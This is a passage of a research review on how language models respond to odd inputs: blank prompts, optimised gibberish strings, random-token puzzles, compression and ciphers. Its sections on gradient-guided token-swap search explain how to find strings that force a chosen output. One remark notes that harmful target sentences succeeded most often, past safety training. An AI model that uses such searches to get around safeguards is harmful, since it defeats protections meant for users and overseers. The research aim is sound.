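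A simpler explanation for Nicholls's themes is that Claude had access to saved notes about its user, whose research concerns such delusions. The commenter who reported almost nothing but safety themes had mostly asked for "the transcript below". People also tend to post their most striking results. By 2026, pretraining text probably also contains a lot of writing by and about chatbots, so a base model might produce some of Claude's phrases too.

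The map-makers are harder to explain away. Among 160 early replies in the hobbyist's study, 14 had a first line containing the stem "cartograph", and the title "The Cartographer's Confession" came up repeatedly, though these calls contained no saved notes. Nicholls, working separately, got a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter". It is unlikely that one in eleven human documents opening with a dividing line is about a map-maker. Such favourites also appear in ordinary conversation. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) invited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, to talk about anything it liked, and the model's top topics were "liminal" and "spaces". A narrow set of favourites is more typical of a model after later training than of varied web text.

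Some users feared that Claude was showing them other people's messages. Nicholls could not rule this out but thought it very unlikely, since the replies were full of details from Nicholls's own life and a model trained on conversations can invent a user's message without copying one. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote in August. From 2 August, the prompt no longer worked reliably for Nicholls on Opus 5. Some LessWrong users also reported a fix, but others had never reproduced the effect on Anthropic's website, even after dozens of attempts.

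The decisive comparison would be to send the same unfinished prompts to Opus 5 and its base model, as janus and JDP did with " SolidGoldMagikarp" for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic doesn't offer the base model. On the present evidence, Opus 5 was continuing text as a base model does, but with probabilities that its later training had changed. The same holds for gpt-oss and for the questions in Magpie. Samples from a chat model therefore show its human-text prior as changed by later training, and seeing what pretraining alone produced requires samples from a base model.

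The stories that models write after prompts such as `---` are weak evidence about a simplicity prior. The shortest programs that continue `---` would print more dashes or repeat some other pattern, while a program that writes a story must contain a vocabulary and a grammar. The stories show that pretraining on human text outweighs any preference for short programs at the start of a document, but pretraining should outweigh it most easily there, because every training document has a beginning.

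## Gibberish and machine-optimised strings

A string of random tokens gives a model more text to work with than a nearly empty prompt, but nothing in it points to a particular reply. If 20 tokens are drawn at random from the 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary, nearly all of them are familiar to the model and only their order is new. According to *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), chat models typically answer such strings by saying that the question makes no sense. If the random tokens follow a rule, such as an exact repeat, the model has something to predict.

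A few random strings have drastic effects by chance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They drew random numbers, converted them into tokens using another model's input table, and measured how long and repetitive the replies were. At each stage, they kept the strings with the most extreme replies and tried variations on them. If a tenth of the strings qualify at each of three stages, the final ones are in the most extreme 0.1%. All 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long replies to some strings. The estimated probabilities varied widely between models and between ways of drawing the strings, and they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

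A researcher can also start from a target text and search for a string that makes the model write it. The string usually looks as meaningless as a random one, but it carries information about the target because the search selected it for its effect. Such strings may exist because the network's behaviour on gibberish is arbitrary, so that a search can find a string for almost any output. Another possible explanation is that the strings contain words and fragments that the model learned to use in ordinary text.

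### How the search works

Let $p$ be the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ the tokens of the target. The loss to be lowered is

$$L(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Training lowers a loss by changing the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the program changes the prompt. It can't change a token by a small amount, so it first computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input vector at one position. If the current token has the input vector $v$ and a candidate has $v'$, swapping them changes the loss by roughly

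$$\Delta L \approx (v' - v) \cdot g$$

Suppose the current token's vector $v$ is (1, 0) and the gradient $g$ is (0.5, −0.2). Swapping in a token with the vector (0, 1) gives an estimated change in loss of −0.7, which looks promising, while a token with (2, 1) gives +0.3. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and two tokens' vectors can be far apart, so the program runs the model on a sample of promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so researchers run this search on open models.

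About $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens can be made from Llama 2's vocabulary, and Cherepanova and Zou's search tested at most 256,000 candidates per target. If a string's effect were unrelated to the effects of strings that differ from it by one token, a search of that size would almost never succeed. The search works because swapping a single token often makes the target slightly more likely, and further swaps can build on that gain. So a network's behaviour on gibberish is at least not arbitrary in the way a table of random answers would be.

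### Making a model write a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou tested four chat models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and two versions of Vicuna, a model finetuned on conversations that users had shared. Each search for a string began with 20 exclamation marks and ran for 1,000 rounds. The 800 target texts were 200 sentences each from Wikipedia, news headlines, business emails and a collection of harmful text. They counted a string as successful if the model's reply at temperature 0 contained the exact target text.

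| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Business emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

In all four models, the search succeeded most often on the harmful sentences, which suggests that safety training did not extend to such strings.

Short targets were much easier than long ones. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% for the smaller Vicuna and 71% for the smaller Llama. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20% for the Vicuna and below 10% for the Llama. Lengthening the optimised string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the smaller Llama's success rate from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on headlines.

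The models also had higher success rates on collections of text they found more predictable, although Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend for individual sentences. When the target was a string of random tokens, fewer than 3% of searches succeeded. A 20-token prompt has room for a random 10-token target and a request to copy it, so the difficulty is probably in finding such a prompt one swap at a time. Getting the first few words of an ordinary sentence right makes the rest likely, whereas the search has to force each random token separately.

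Many of the successful strings that Cherepanova and Zou print contain hints of their target. The string that produced "Porrorchis is a genus of worms belonging to the family Plagiorhynchidae" contains "genus" and "family" and ends with a fragment that begins "Por". Another string, which made Llama write that Zatrephes modesta is a moth of the family Erebidae, contains "family" and ends with "Zatre".

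In one equally informative failure, the target described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The string contained "Mosk", "zweiten" (German for "second"), "finishing", "Russian" and "Studio". Vicuna wrote nearly the same sentence but named a different Russian band, which nothing in the string ruled out.

Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", though the targets never do, and some strings for headlines contain "news" or "title". These words would often occur near such sentences on web pages. On average, only about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also occur in its target, and the number of shared tokens was not significantly related to success.

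The strings are as improbable to the model as random ones. For the smaller Llama, the average loss per token was 11.73 on optimised strings, 11.56 on random strings and 4.10 on natural prompts. (Cherepanova and Zou call these figures perplexities, but they are evidently logarithms of perplexities, because other figures on the same scale are below 1, which a perplexity can't be.) A model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would do better on the optimised strings, with a loss of 10.4. Cherepanova and Zou also report that successive tokens are slightly more regular in optimised strings than in random ones. This is weak evidence, because 800 strings of 20 tokens are far too few to estimate the frequencies of a billion possible pairs.

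Llama sometimes gave the target a higher probability after one of these strings than after the plain request "Repeat this sentence". Its average loss on Wikipedia targets was 0.60 after optimised strings and 1.9 after the request. For the smaller Vicuna, the request gave the lower loss, at 0.09 against 0.26. The models may differ because Llama tends to begin with a polite preamble, which would make the first word of the target unlikely.

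Most successful strings stop working after a small change. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Reordering four tokens broke over 95%, and deleting the punctuation broke 97%. The test is strict, because a reply that differs from the target by one word counts as a failure.

### Evil twins

Most prompts allow many good replies, so a string that replaces a prompt should preserve the probabilities of all of them. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measured how far a string $p$ falls short of an original prompt $p^*$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

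$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

where the average runs over replies $d$ that the model writes to the original prompt. A divergence of zero means that the two prompts have exactly the same effect. The researchers sampled 100 replies from Vicuna to each of 100 instructions. They then searched for the string that made those replies most probable, which is the same as minimising the divergence on the sample.

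For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a garbled string containing "Produ", "cation of stars" and "efect". Its divergence was 4.4, so a typical reply was about 80 times less probable after the string than after the original. GPT-4, shown the same replies and asked to guess the prompt, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This readable question had a divergence of 16.3, so a typical reply was about 12 million times less probable after it than after the original. Searches improved on GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when they started from that guess, and in 54% when they started from arbitrary tokens.

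Melamed and colleagues then gave other models the strings they had found with Vicuna, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 3. Vicuna itself got the top rating on 71% of the strings, Gemini Pro on 75%, GPT-3.5-turbo on 63%, GPT-4 on 62% and Claude 3 Haiku on 36%.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses and many strings kept some of the words. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two", so a person who knew that word could answer it. To measure what the search itself contributes, one would have to give the other models only the remaining readable words and compare the ratings.

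In a separate test, Melamed and colleagues optimised strings, starting from arbitrary tokens, on Pythia models of different sizes that were all trained on the same text in the same order. Strings optimised on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but strings from smaller models did worse on larger ones. If the strings relied only on accidents of one model's weights, they should not transfer in either direction. The asymmetry suggests that some strings from small models exploit weaknesses that larger models lack.

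Even tokens that looked like junk contributed to the optimised strings' effect. Replacing single tokens with a placeholder generally weakened these strings more than it weakened natural prompts. Shuffling the word order damaged natural prompts more than optimised strings in every Pythia model, but in Mistral the optimised strings were usually more sensitive.

### Gibberish versions of ordinary text

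Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asked whether a string found for one task remains usable in another. They shuffled the words of an ordinary passage and inserted exclamation marks. They then searched for token changes that raised the probability that two models, Mistral 7B and a Vicuna model, would translate the string back into the original.

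They next put the strings in front of ordinary questions about the passage. One set of 100 passages described invented people and companies, so a model could not answer from memory, and the other was 100 simple school maths problems.

| Text given to five models not used in the search | Questions about invented entities | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
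| Optimised gibberish | 80% | 54% |

The five models included GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The shuffled passages contain all the original words, so the extra 26 or 27 points must come from something the search added. The search may have put related words back near each other, such as a number and the thing it counts.

Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most important 70% of the words, in their normal order, and the models solved far fewer maths problems than with the optimised strings. But the printed example of this shorter text lacks one of the three numbers needed for the answer, all of which appear in the gibberish version, so the comparison favours the gibberish.

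They also finetuned base models on 1,000 instructions with good answers, after replacing the instructions with gibberish versions. On a benchmark of general questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 74.8% after training on the gibberish, compared with 76.0% after training on the readable instructions. It scored 62.7% with random tokens as instructions and 63.1% with empty instructions. So the gibberish kept information that the model could use in training. All versions had the same readable answers, which explains how a model could learn something even when the instructions were random.

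Training on gibberish can also help a model process new gibberish. Duan and colleagues finetuned Mistral and Llama models on gibberish maths problems. On average, these models solved 31.8% of new problems in the same form, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable problems. The search that produces the gibberish seems to leave patterns that a model can learn.

The title's claim that these strings are "features" depends on how much of the original wording survives. Duan and colleagues concede that their strings inevitably contain tokens from the original text. When they removed those tokens from the starting string and barred the search from using them, the results were significantly worse. They also measured each token's importance by deleting it and seeing how far the network's final vector moved. Tokens from the original text mostly mattered more than the added ones. The models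 can evidently pick out familiar words from noise and guess how they fit together, as people can.

### Arbitrary behaviour or familiar fragments

If a network's response to gibberish is an accident of its weights, a string found on one model should rarely work on another that was trained separately. Almost any change to the string should destroy its effect, and its tokens need not be related to the target. If the strings work because they contain fragments familiar from training, they should transfer to models trained on similar text. Replacing a meaningful word with a related one should change little, and some tokens should be removable without losing the effect.

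The best support for the first view is how much a search can change a model's predictions. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for up to 10 tokens that would change the model's top prediction for the next token when placed before a Wikipedia passage. In models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they could make any of the 75 most likely tokens the top prediction at least 85% of the time. For some of the least likely tokens, four or fewer added tokens were enough. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this approach, explains that, in theory, longer additions leave fewer outputs out of reach. But these targets are single tokens, and a familiar fragment could also make an unlikely word likely.

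The results on transfer between models favour the explanation based on fragments. Besides the strings found with Vicuna, Mistral and Pythia, an early example comes from *RLPrompt* (2022), which used trial and error with rewards to find prompts for ordinary tasks. When the researchers moved its prompts for rewriting reviews in a different style to another model, every one worked better than a random prompt. Another of its prompts, "imentariesariesaryary", let the model RoBERTa sort news articles by topic with 80% accuracy. That prompt contains no word related to news, however, so fragments can't easily explain why it works.

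The strings' fragility has a pattern, although it looks like evidence for arbitrary behaviour. The most detailed study, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), analysed 208 strings of 10 tokens that made Pythia 6.9B write a chosen continuation. It found that 73% of the strings could be shortened without changing the output, by 2.6 tokens on average. About four fifths of the tokens are needed, which fits with Cherepanova and Zou's finding that deleting a random token usually breaks a string.

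The last token was almost always necessary. Rakotonirina and colleagues searched the Pile, Pythia's training text, for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Most pairs inside the strings never occur there, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in normal writing. For example, one string contains "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and Pythia continues it with a sentence from a film review.

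They also replaced each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others had only a few, which tended to be similar in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Some swaps changed the output in a sensible way, which would not be expected if the string were an accidental trigger. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", Pythia's output changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

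Natural prompts were fragile in similar ways. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61% of the tokens in these prompts without changing the continuation, but shuffling the remaining tokens changed it almost completely. Gibberish strings are therefore fragile partly because exact continuations are easily disrupted in general. Their sample may favour readable strings, since it includes only targets for which the search succeeded within 50 rounds.

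Other findings don't fit the fragment account so well. Shuffling the optimised strings changed the output almost completely even when the last token stayed in place, so the strings are more than a collection of keywords. A later paper, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), reports that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are relatively rare in the training data. A small part of a model's internal activity was enough to tell these prompts from natural text, so the model does not process them simply as badly written sentences. The large effect of deleting punctuation is still unexplained.

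Overall, the evidence suggests that the strings work mainly because of fragments, and that quirks of the particular model contribute to the exact wording it produces. Retraining the same model from a new random start and testing the old strings on it would show how large that contribution is.

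## Unfamiliar inputs that follow a rule

The optimised strings looked like nonsense but probably worked through fragments the models had learned from ordinary text. Other inputs resemble nothing in human writing but follow a short rule, such as a pattern of randomly chosen tokens or a photograph converted to a list of numbers. A learner with a simplicity prior should continue such an input correctly after a few examples, because the rule is equally short whatever symbols express it. A model that relied only on having read similar text should fail.

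### Patterns written in random tokens

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tested text-davinci-003 on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids with their transformed versions, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With the colours written as digits, the model solved 85 of 800 puzzles. The researchers then replaced the ten digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that a grid might consist of "falls", "Chev" and "2010". The model still solved an average of 44 puzzles across five random sets of tokens.

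Some of the puzzles may have been in the model's training text, so Mirchandani and colleagues also generated new rules by chaining simple operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating. Given "5 3 0, 3 5; 7 6 1, 6 7; 4 8 5," a model should write "8 4", because the rule is to drop the third number and swap the other two. On these generated rules, text-davinci-003 scored 75% with ordinary symbols and 58% with random tokens.

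These results lie between the two predictions. A model that needed familiar symbols would have scored close to zero. A model with a simplicity prior should have scored about as well with the new symbols as with the old ones, because the rule stays the same and the examples supply the tokens. Undertrained tokens explain little of the drop in score. If they make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, a random set of ten tokens contains one only about 1% to 10% of the time. A more likely cause is that the model had read many patterns made of digits and few made of unrelated words.

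The way the tokenizer splits a pattern can also hide its rule. The string "8686", written without spaces, may reach the model as two copies of the token "86" instead of four separate digits, which hides a rule about swapping neighbouring digits. According to Mirchandani and colleagues, such splitting is why earlier language models had seemed unable to solve any ARC puzzles.

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the benchmark. The model was tested on the standard puzzles, not on versions in random tokens, so the result doesn't show how much it depends on familiar symbols.

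Grammar provides a milder test, because a sentence can follow a common rule with rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) gave seven base models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability. On one kind of passive sentence, the score fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. When the choice was between "that" and a question word, it fell only from 96.0% to 94.9%. Whether a passive is grammatical depends on the verb (people can be insulted but not smiled), so a model must have learned about the particular verb as well as the rule, while the choice of "that" depends more on the structure of the sentence.

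Splitting familiar text into tokens in an unusual way also gives a model unfamiliar input. Models often tolerate this, but not always. When Tang and colleagues removed merge rules from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 9.7% of its normal tokens began to fail.

### Images and sound

The figures showing that Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC come from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023). The experiments used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each model compressed every piece separately, so it could learn about an image only from the earlier part of the same patch. The experiments also included three small transformers trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so a figure above 100 means the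 file grew.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 0.2 million parameters | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 |
| Transformer, 0.8 million parameters | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 | 200.1 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
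| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |

A model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would score 100% on everything. The small transformers did much worse because they confidently predicted text. The smallest scored 194%, using about 15.5 bits for each 8-bit pixel, almost as many as it used for each random byte. The largest of the three did best on Wikipedia but worst on everything else.

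So training on a narrow body of text does not by itself produce a general pattern finder. Llama 2 did find regularities in images and speech, but it has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers and was trained on far more varied text. The comparison can't separate the effects of model size and text variety.

A later test on audio was less favourable. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to more kinds of recording, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. FLAC compressed better than the language model on nearly every dataset. On 8-bit recordings from a birdsong collection, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. The language model compressed better on two 8-bit datasets, one of them a set of spoken digits that FLAC could not shrink at all.

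The paper concludes that general-purpose text models do not transfer well to audio. That is fair as a comparison with FLAC, which was designed for sound, but a network trained on text must still have predicted the recordings far better than chance to achieve a fourfold reduction. It is harder to judge how much skill this took, because a recording with long quiet stretches is easy for any predictor that adapts to what it has just read.

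### Patterns in human text

The training data can explain these successes without a built-in preference for simple rules. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that human writing is full of series in which every item follows the same pattern. Examples include verb tables, price lists, exercises with answers and computer logs. A network that learns to continue such series lowers its loss on all of them at once, so training favors a general mechanism for completing patterns. In one of the paper's examples, only the vowel changes from word to word, and a model should complete the series with the made-up word "cruck".

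A puzzle written in random tokens therefore has a familiar form, even though its symbols are new. Whether the training data cover it depends on the function $\phi$ that turns a context into numbers. The puzzle has no near neighbours in the training data if $\phi$ records the tokens themselves, but it may have millions if $\phi$ records only which positions hold the same token. Mirchandani's results are equally compatible with a simplicity prior and with a skill that the model learned from well-covered text.

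The skill may also act like a simplicity prior. People mostly write patterns with short descriptions, because other people have to follow them, so a network that learned from human text which patterns to expect would come to expect simple ones.

The data are probably not the whole explanation either, because the architecture also influences what a network learns from them. Mirchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers learned to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt when a few items in the training data were very common and most were rare, as words are in language. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not necessarily learn to do this.

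To separate the two explanations, researchers need networks that never read human text, or rules that are simple but rare in it.

### Networks that have read no human text

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models prefer simple number sequences. They defined small languages of arithmetic expressions and measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the shortest expression that generates it. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and the larger GPT-3 models had a stronger preference than the smaller ones. GPT models with random starting weights also preferred simple sequences. These models had seen no data, so their preference must be part of their inductive bias.

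Goldblum and colleagues use this to answer an old argument against general-purpose learners. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learners do equally well on unseen examples when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data, which means 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions. But nearly all of those labellings are noise. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more, while real data usually compress well, so a learner that prefers simple rules can beat chance on real data. They also trained image networks on tables from unrelated fields, such as records of airline delays, and the networks learned real regularities even though the tables had no spatial structure.

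The benefit of simplicity has a precise statement. If a rule $h$ has a description of $K(h)$ bits and makes errors at a rate $\hat{R}(h)$ on $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new examples satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 training examples perfectly will be wrong on at most 5.9% of new examples from the same source. This guarantee does not apply to the strange prompts discussed here, so a short rule that fits all the training data can still be the wrong rule for them.

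The preference in untrained networks may also be slight, perhaps little more than a tendency to repeat symbols, which counts as simple in almost any language. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, a small untrained transformer spread its probability roughly evenly over all strings of eight *a*'s and *b*'s. That model was tiny and the strings were short, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but together they leave open how much of an untrained network's bias survives training on trillions of tokens.

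In the main experiments of *Rule Extrapolation*, Mészáros, Ujváry and others trained five kinds of small network from scratch on strings that always obey two rules. In one language, every string has as many *a*'s as *b*'s, and all the *a*'s come first. They then gave the trained networks prompts that break the second rule, such as *bbaab*, and checked whether the networks kept to the first when completing the string, for example by adding one more *a*. Every such prompt has a probability of exactly zero under the training distribution, which researchers can rarely guarantee for human text.

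The table shows how often three of the networks followed the rule they could still follow. Chance is the score of a program that picks each token with equal probability. Mamba is a newer design that replaces the transformer's attention with a running summary of the text.

| Rule that can still be kept | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of *a*'s (strings start with *b*) | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
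| Even number of *a*'s (*b*'s come first) | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| As many *a*'s as *b*'s | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

In four of the six languages, the transformer followed the surviving rule far more often than chance on prompts that could not have appeared in its training data. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the claim that models depend on training coverage, though the scores are slightly inflated because the researchers report the highest accuracy each network reached.

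The results fit a general preference for short descriptions less well. A program needs only one bit of memory to check whether a number is even, but comparing two counts takes memory that grows with the length of the string. The even-number rule is simpler by that measure, yet the transformer failed on it and did well on the comparison rule, while the LSTM did the reverse. All the networks learned from the same strings, so the difference comes from their architectures. The transformer also scored below chance on ordinary prompts in both even-number languages, so its failure is not specific to strange prompts. On the first of these languages, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 46 points across random starts, so the starting weights mattered too.

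The paper also proposes how an ideal learner should complete an impossible prompt. An ordinary mixture over sources leaves the next token undefined there, so the proposal treats each explanation $p_i$ as a list of next-token probabilities after every prompt, including prompts that the explanation itself would never produce. For a prompt $x$ and training data $D$,

$$p(a \mid x, D) = \sum_i w_i(D)\,p_i(a \mid x), \qquad w_i(D) \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\,p_i(D)$$

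The training data determine how much weight each explanation gets, and the prompt does not change those weights. Suppose two explanations both predict the training strings perfectly, but after an impossible prompt one keeps balancing the counts and the other stops at once. If the first has a description 5 bits shorter, it is favoured by 32 to 1, and more training strings will never change those odds. Solomonoff's guarantee that enough data outweighs the prior fails here, so the completion always depends on the prior.

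The researchers present this as a standard for judging networks, though nobody can compute it exactly. As evidence that transformers resemble it, they report that the transformer learned the order of the letters before it learned to balance their numbers. The order is the easier rule to generate, but almost any gradual learner would learn an easier rule first.

### Simple rules that are rare in text

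A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The 25 possible shifts are about equally simple, since naming any of them takes under 5 bits, but some are more common than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook example.

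McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences encoded with each shift. The prompt always gave the size of the shift and a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and under 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

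The same thing happened with other pairs of tasks that differ little in difficulty.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's score | Rare version | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Arithmetic | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Pig Latin | Ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending "-uv" | 13% |
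| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

The common arithmetic formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting also provides a control. In C4, a large public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber mentions of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1. For numbers, "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

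A shift of 2 should not have been forty times harder than a shift of 1 for a learner with a simplicity prior. The model could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words in a separate test, so it had the components it needed. It had evidently learned separate skills for a few popular shifts instead of one rule for all shifts.

McCoy and colleagues asked the model to answer directly, without working step by step, and they claim only that rare tasks are harder for models, not impossible. They also had to estimate task frequencies from public text, because OpenAI has not released its training data. Differences between the two may explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4.

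*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids the second problem by controlling the frequencies. The researchers invented tasks that would hardly occur in normal text, inserted them at chosen rates into the pretraining data of OLMo models, and trained models of several sizes. Only the wider models learned the tasks that were rare in the data. Frequency therefore affects whether a model learns a task, but a larger network needs fewer examples. GPT-4's zeros and near-zeros may reflect its size and training data as much as any fixed limit.

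The probability of the answer matters as well as the commonness of the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences taken from a news site. When the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order, it decoded 13%. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the probability of that sentence in English should be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

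$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

A model that decoded perfectly would give the encoded letters zero probability under every wrong sentence. A model that decodes roughly leaves several candidates open, and how common each one is in English then helps to choose between them. If the true sentence fits the letters 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common in English, the model favours the wrong one by 5 to 1. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is fluent English and keeps the first letter of the sentence, but matches little of the rest.

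The probability of the input had a smaller effect than the probability of the output. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, its accuracy was 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. Bayes' rule predicts that the input matters less, because the model is given the input and only has to choose between possible outputs.

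### Ciphers and reasoning models

Models that reason before answering do much better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It correctly formed 99.9% of the acronyms from second letters, compared with 3% for GPT-4. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks.

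The gap between common and rare versions of a task returned on harder problems. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially more accurately than into reverse order. Decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 12 was as easy as with a shift of 13 when the hidden sentence was likely, but harder when it was unlikely. Accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely, and the model generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The rare version took far more reasoning even where accuracy was equal, as with acronyms.

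Reasoning models may do better because they can divide a rare task into common steps. Decoding a whole sentence with a shift of 12 is unusual, but a model can do it by counting back 12 places from one letter at a time, which is a common operation. On this view, the model still relies on familiar operations but can now combine them in a way it couldn't when it had to answer at once. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias could enter while the model writes each step, or when it chooses between several lines of reasoning and prefers the one that ends in a plausible answer.

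An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits the second suggestion. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, decoded a shift cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned the result because it "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a text, it worked through the cipher correctly but gave the wrong final answer. These are single examples, so they illustrate the tendency but don't measure it.

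*CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it examined often failed on two other ciphers, one that swaps neighbouring letters and the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword sets the shift for each letter. Few ciphers have a shorter description than the swap. Many of the errors were in names, which a model can't guess from the surrounding sentence.

In the most demanding test, *Rashid* (2026) disguised texts in several languages by replacing each letter with another according to a table hidden from the model, then asked the model to identify the language and the cipher. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, the model consistently guessed that the language was English. It could still translate some of the disguised text when the prompt supplied word meanings and example sentences, scoring 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation, compared with 61 for undisguised text. The researchers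 attribute that performance to the word meanings and examples, not to deciphering the text.

A secret table for a 26-letter alphabet takes about 88 bits to specify. English text is so predictable that roughly 30 letters are enough in principle to determine the table, so an ideal learner with a good model of the language and unlimited computation would soon read the text as easily as the original. Practical programs need more text because they work by counting letters. The model's failure shows that it does not search through short explanations as Solomonoff's predictor does, though no network with limited computation could do the full search. Its guess of English for four other languages is more informative, because it had read more English than any other language.

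## Do strange outputs show that predictions rest on data coverage?
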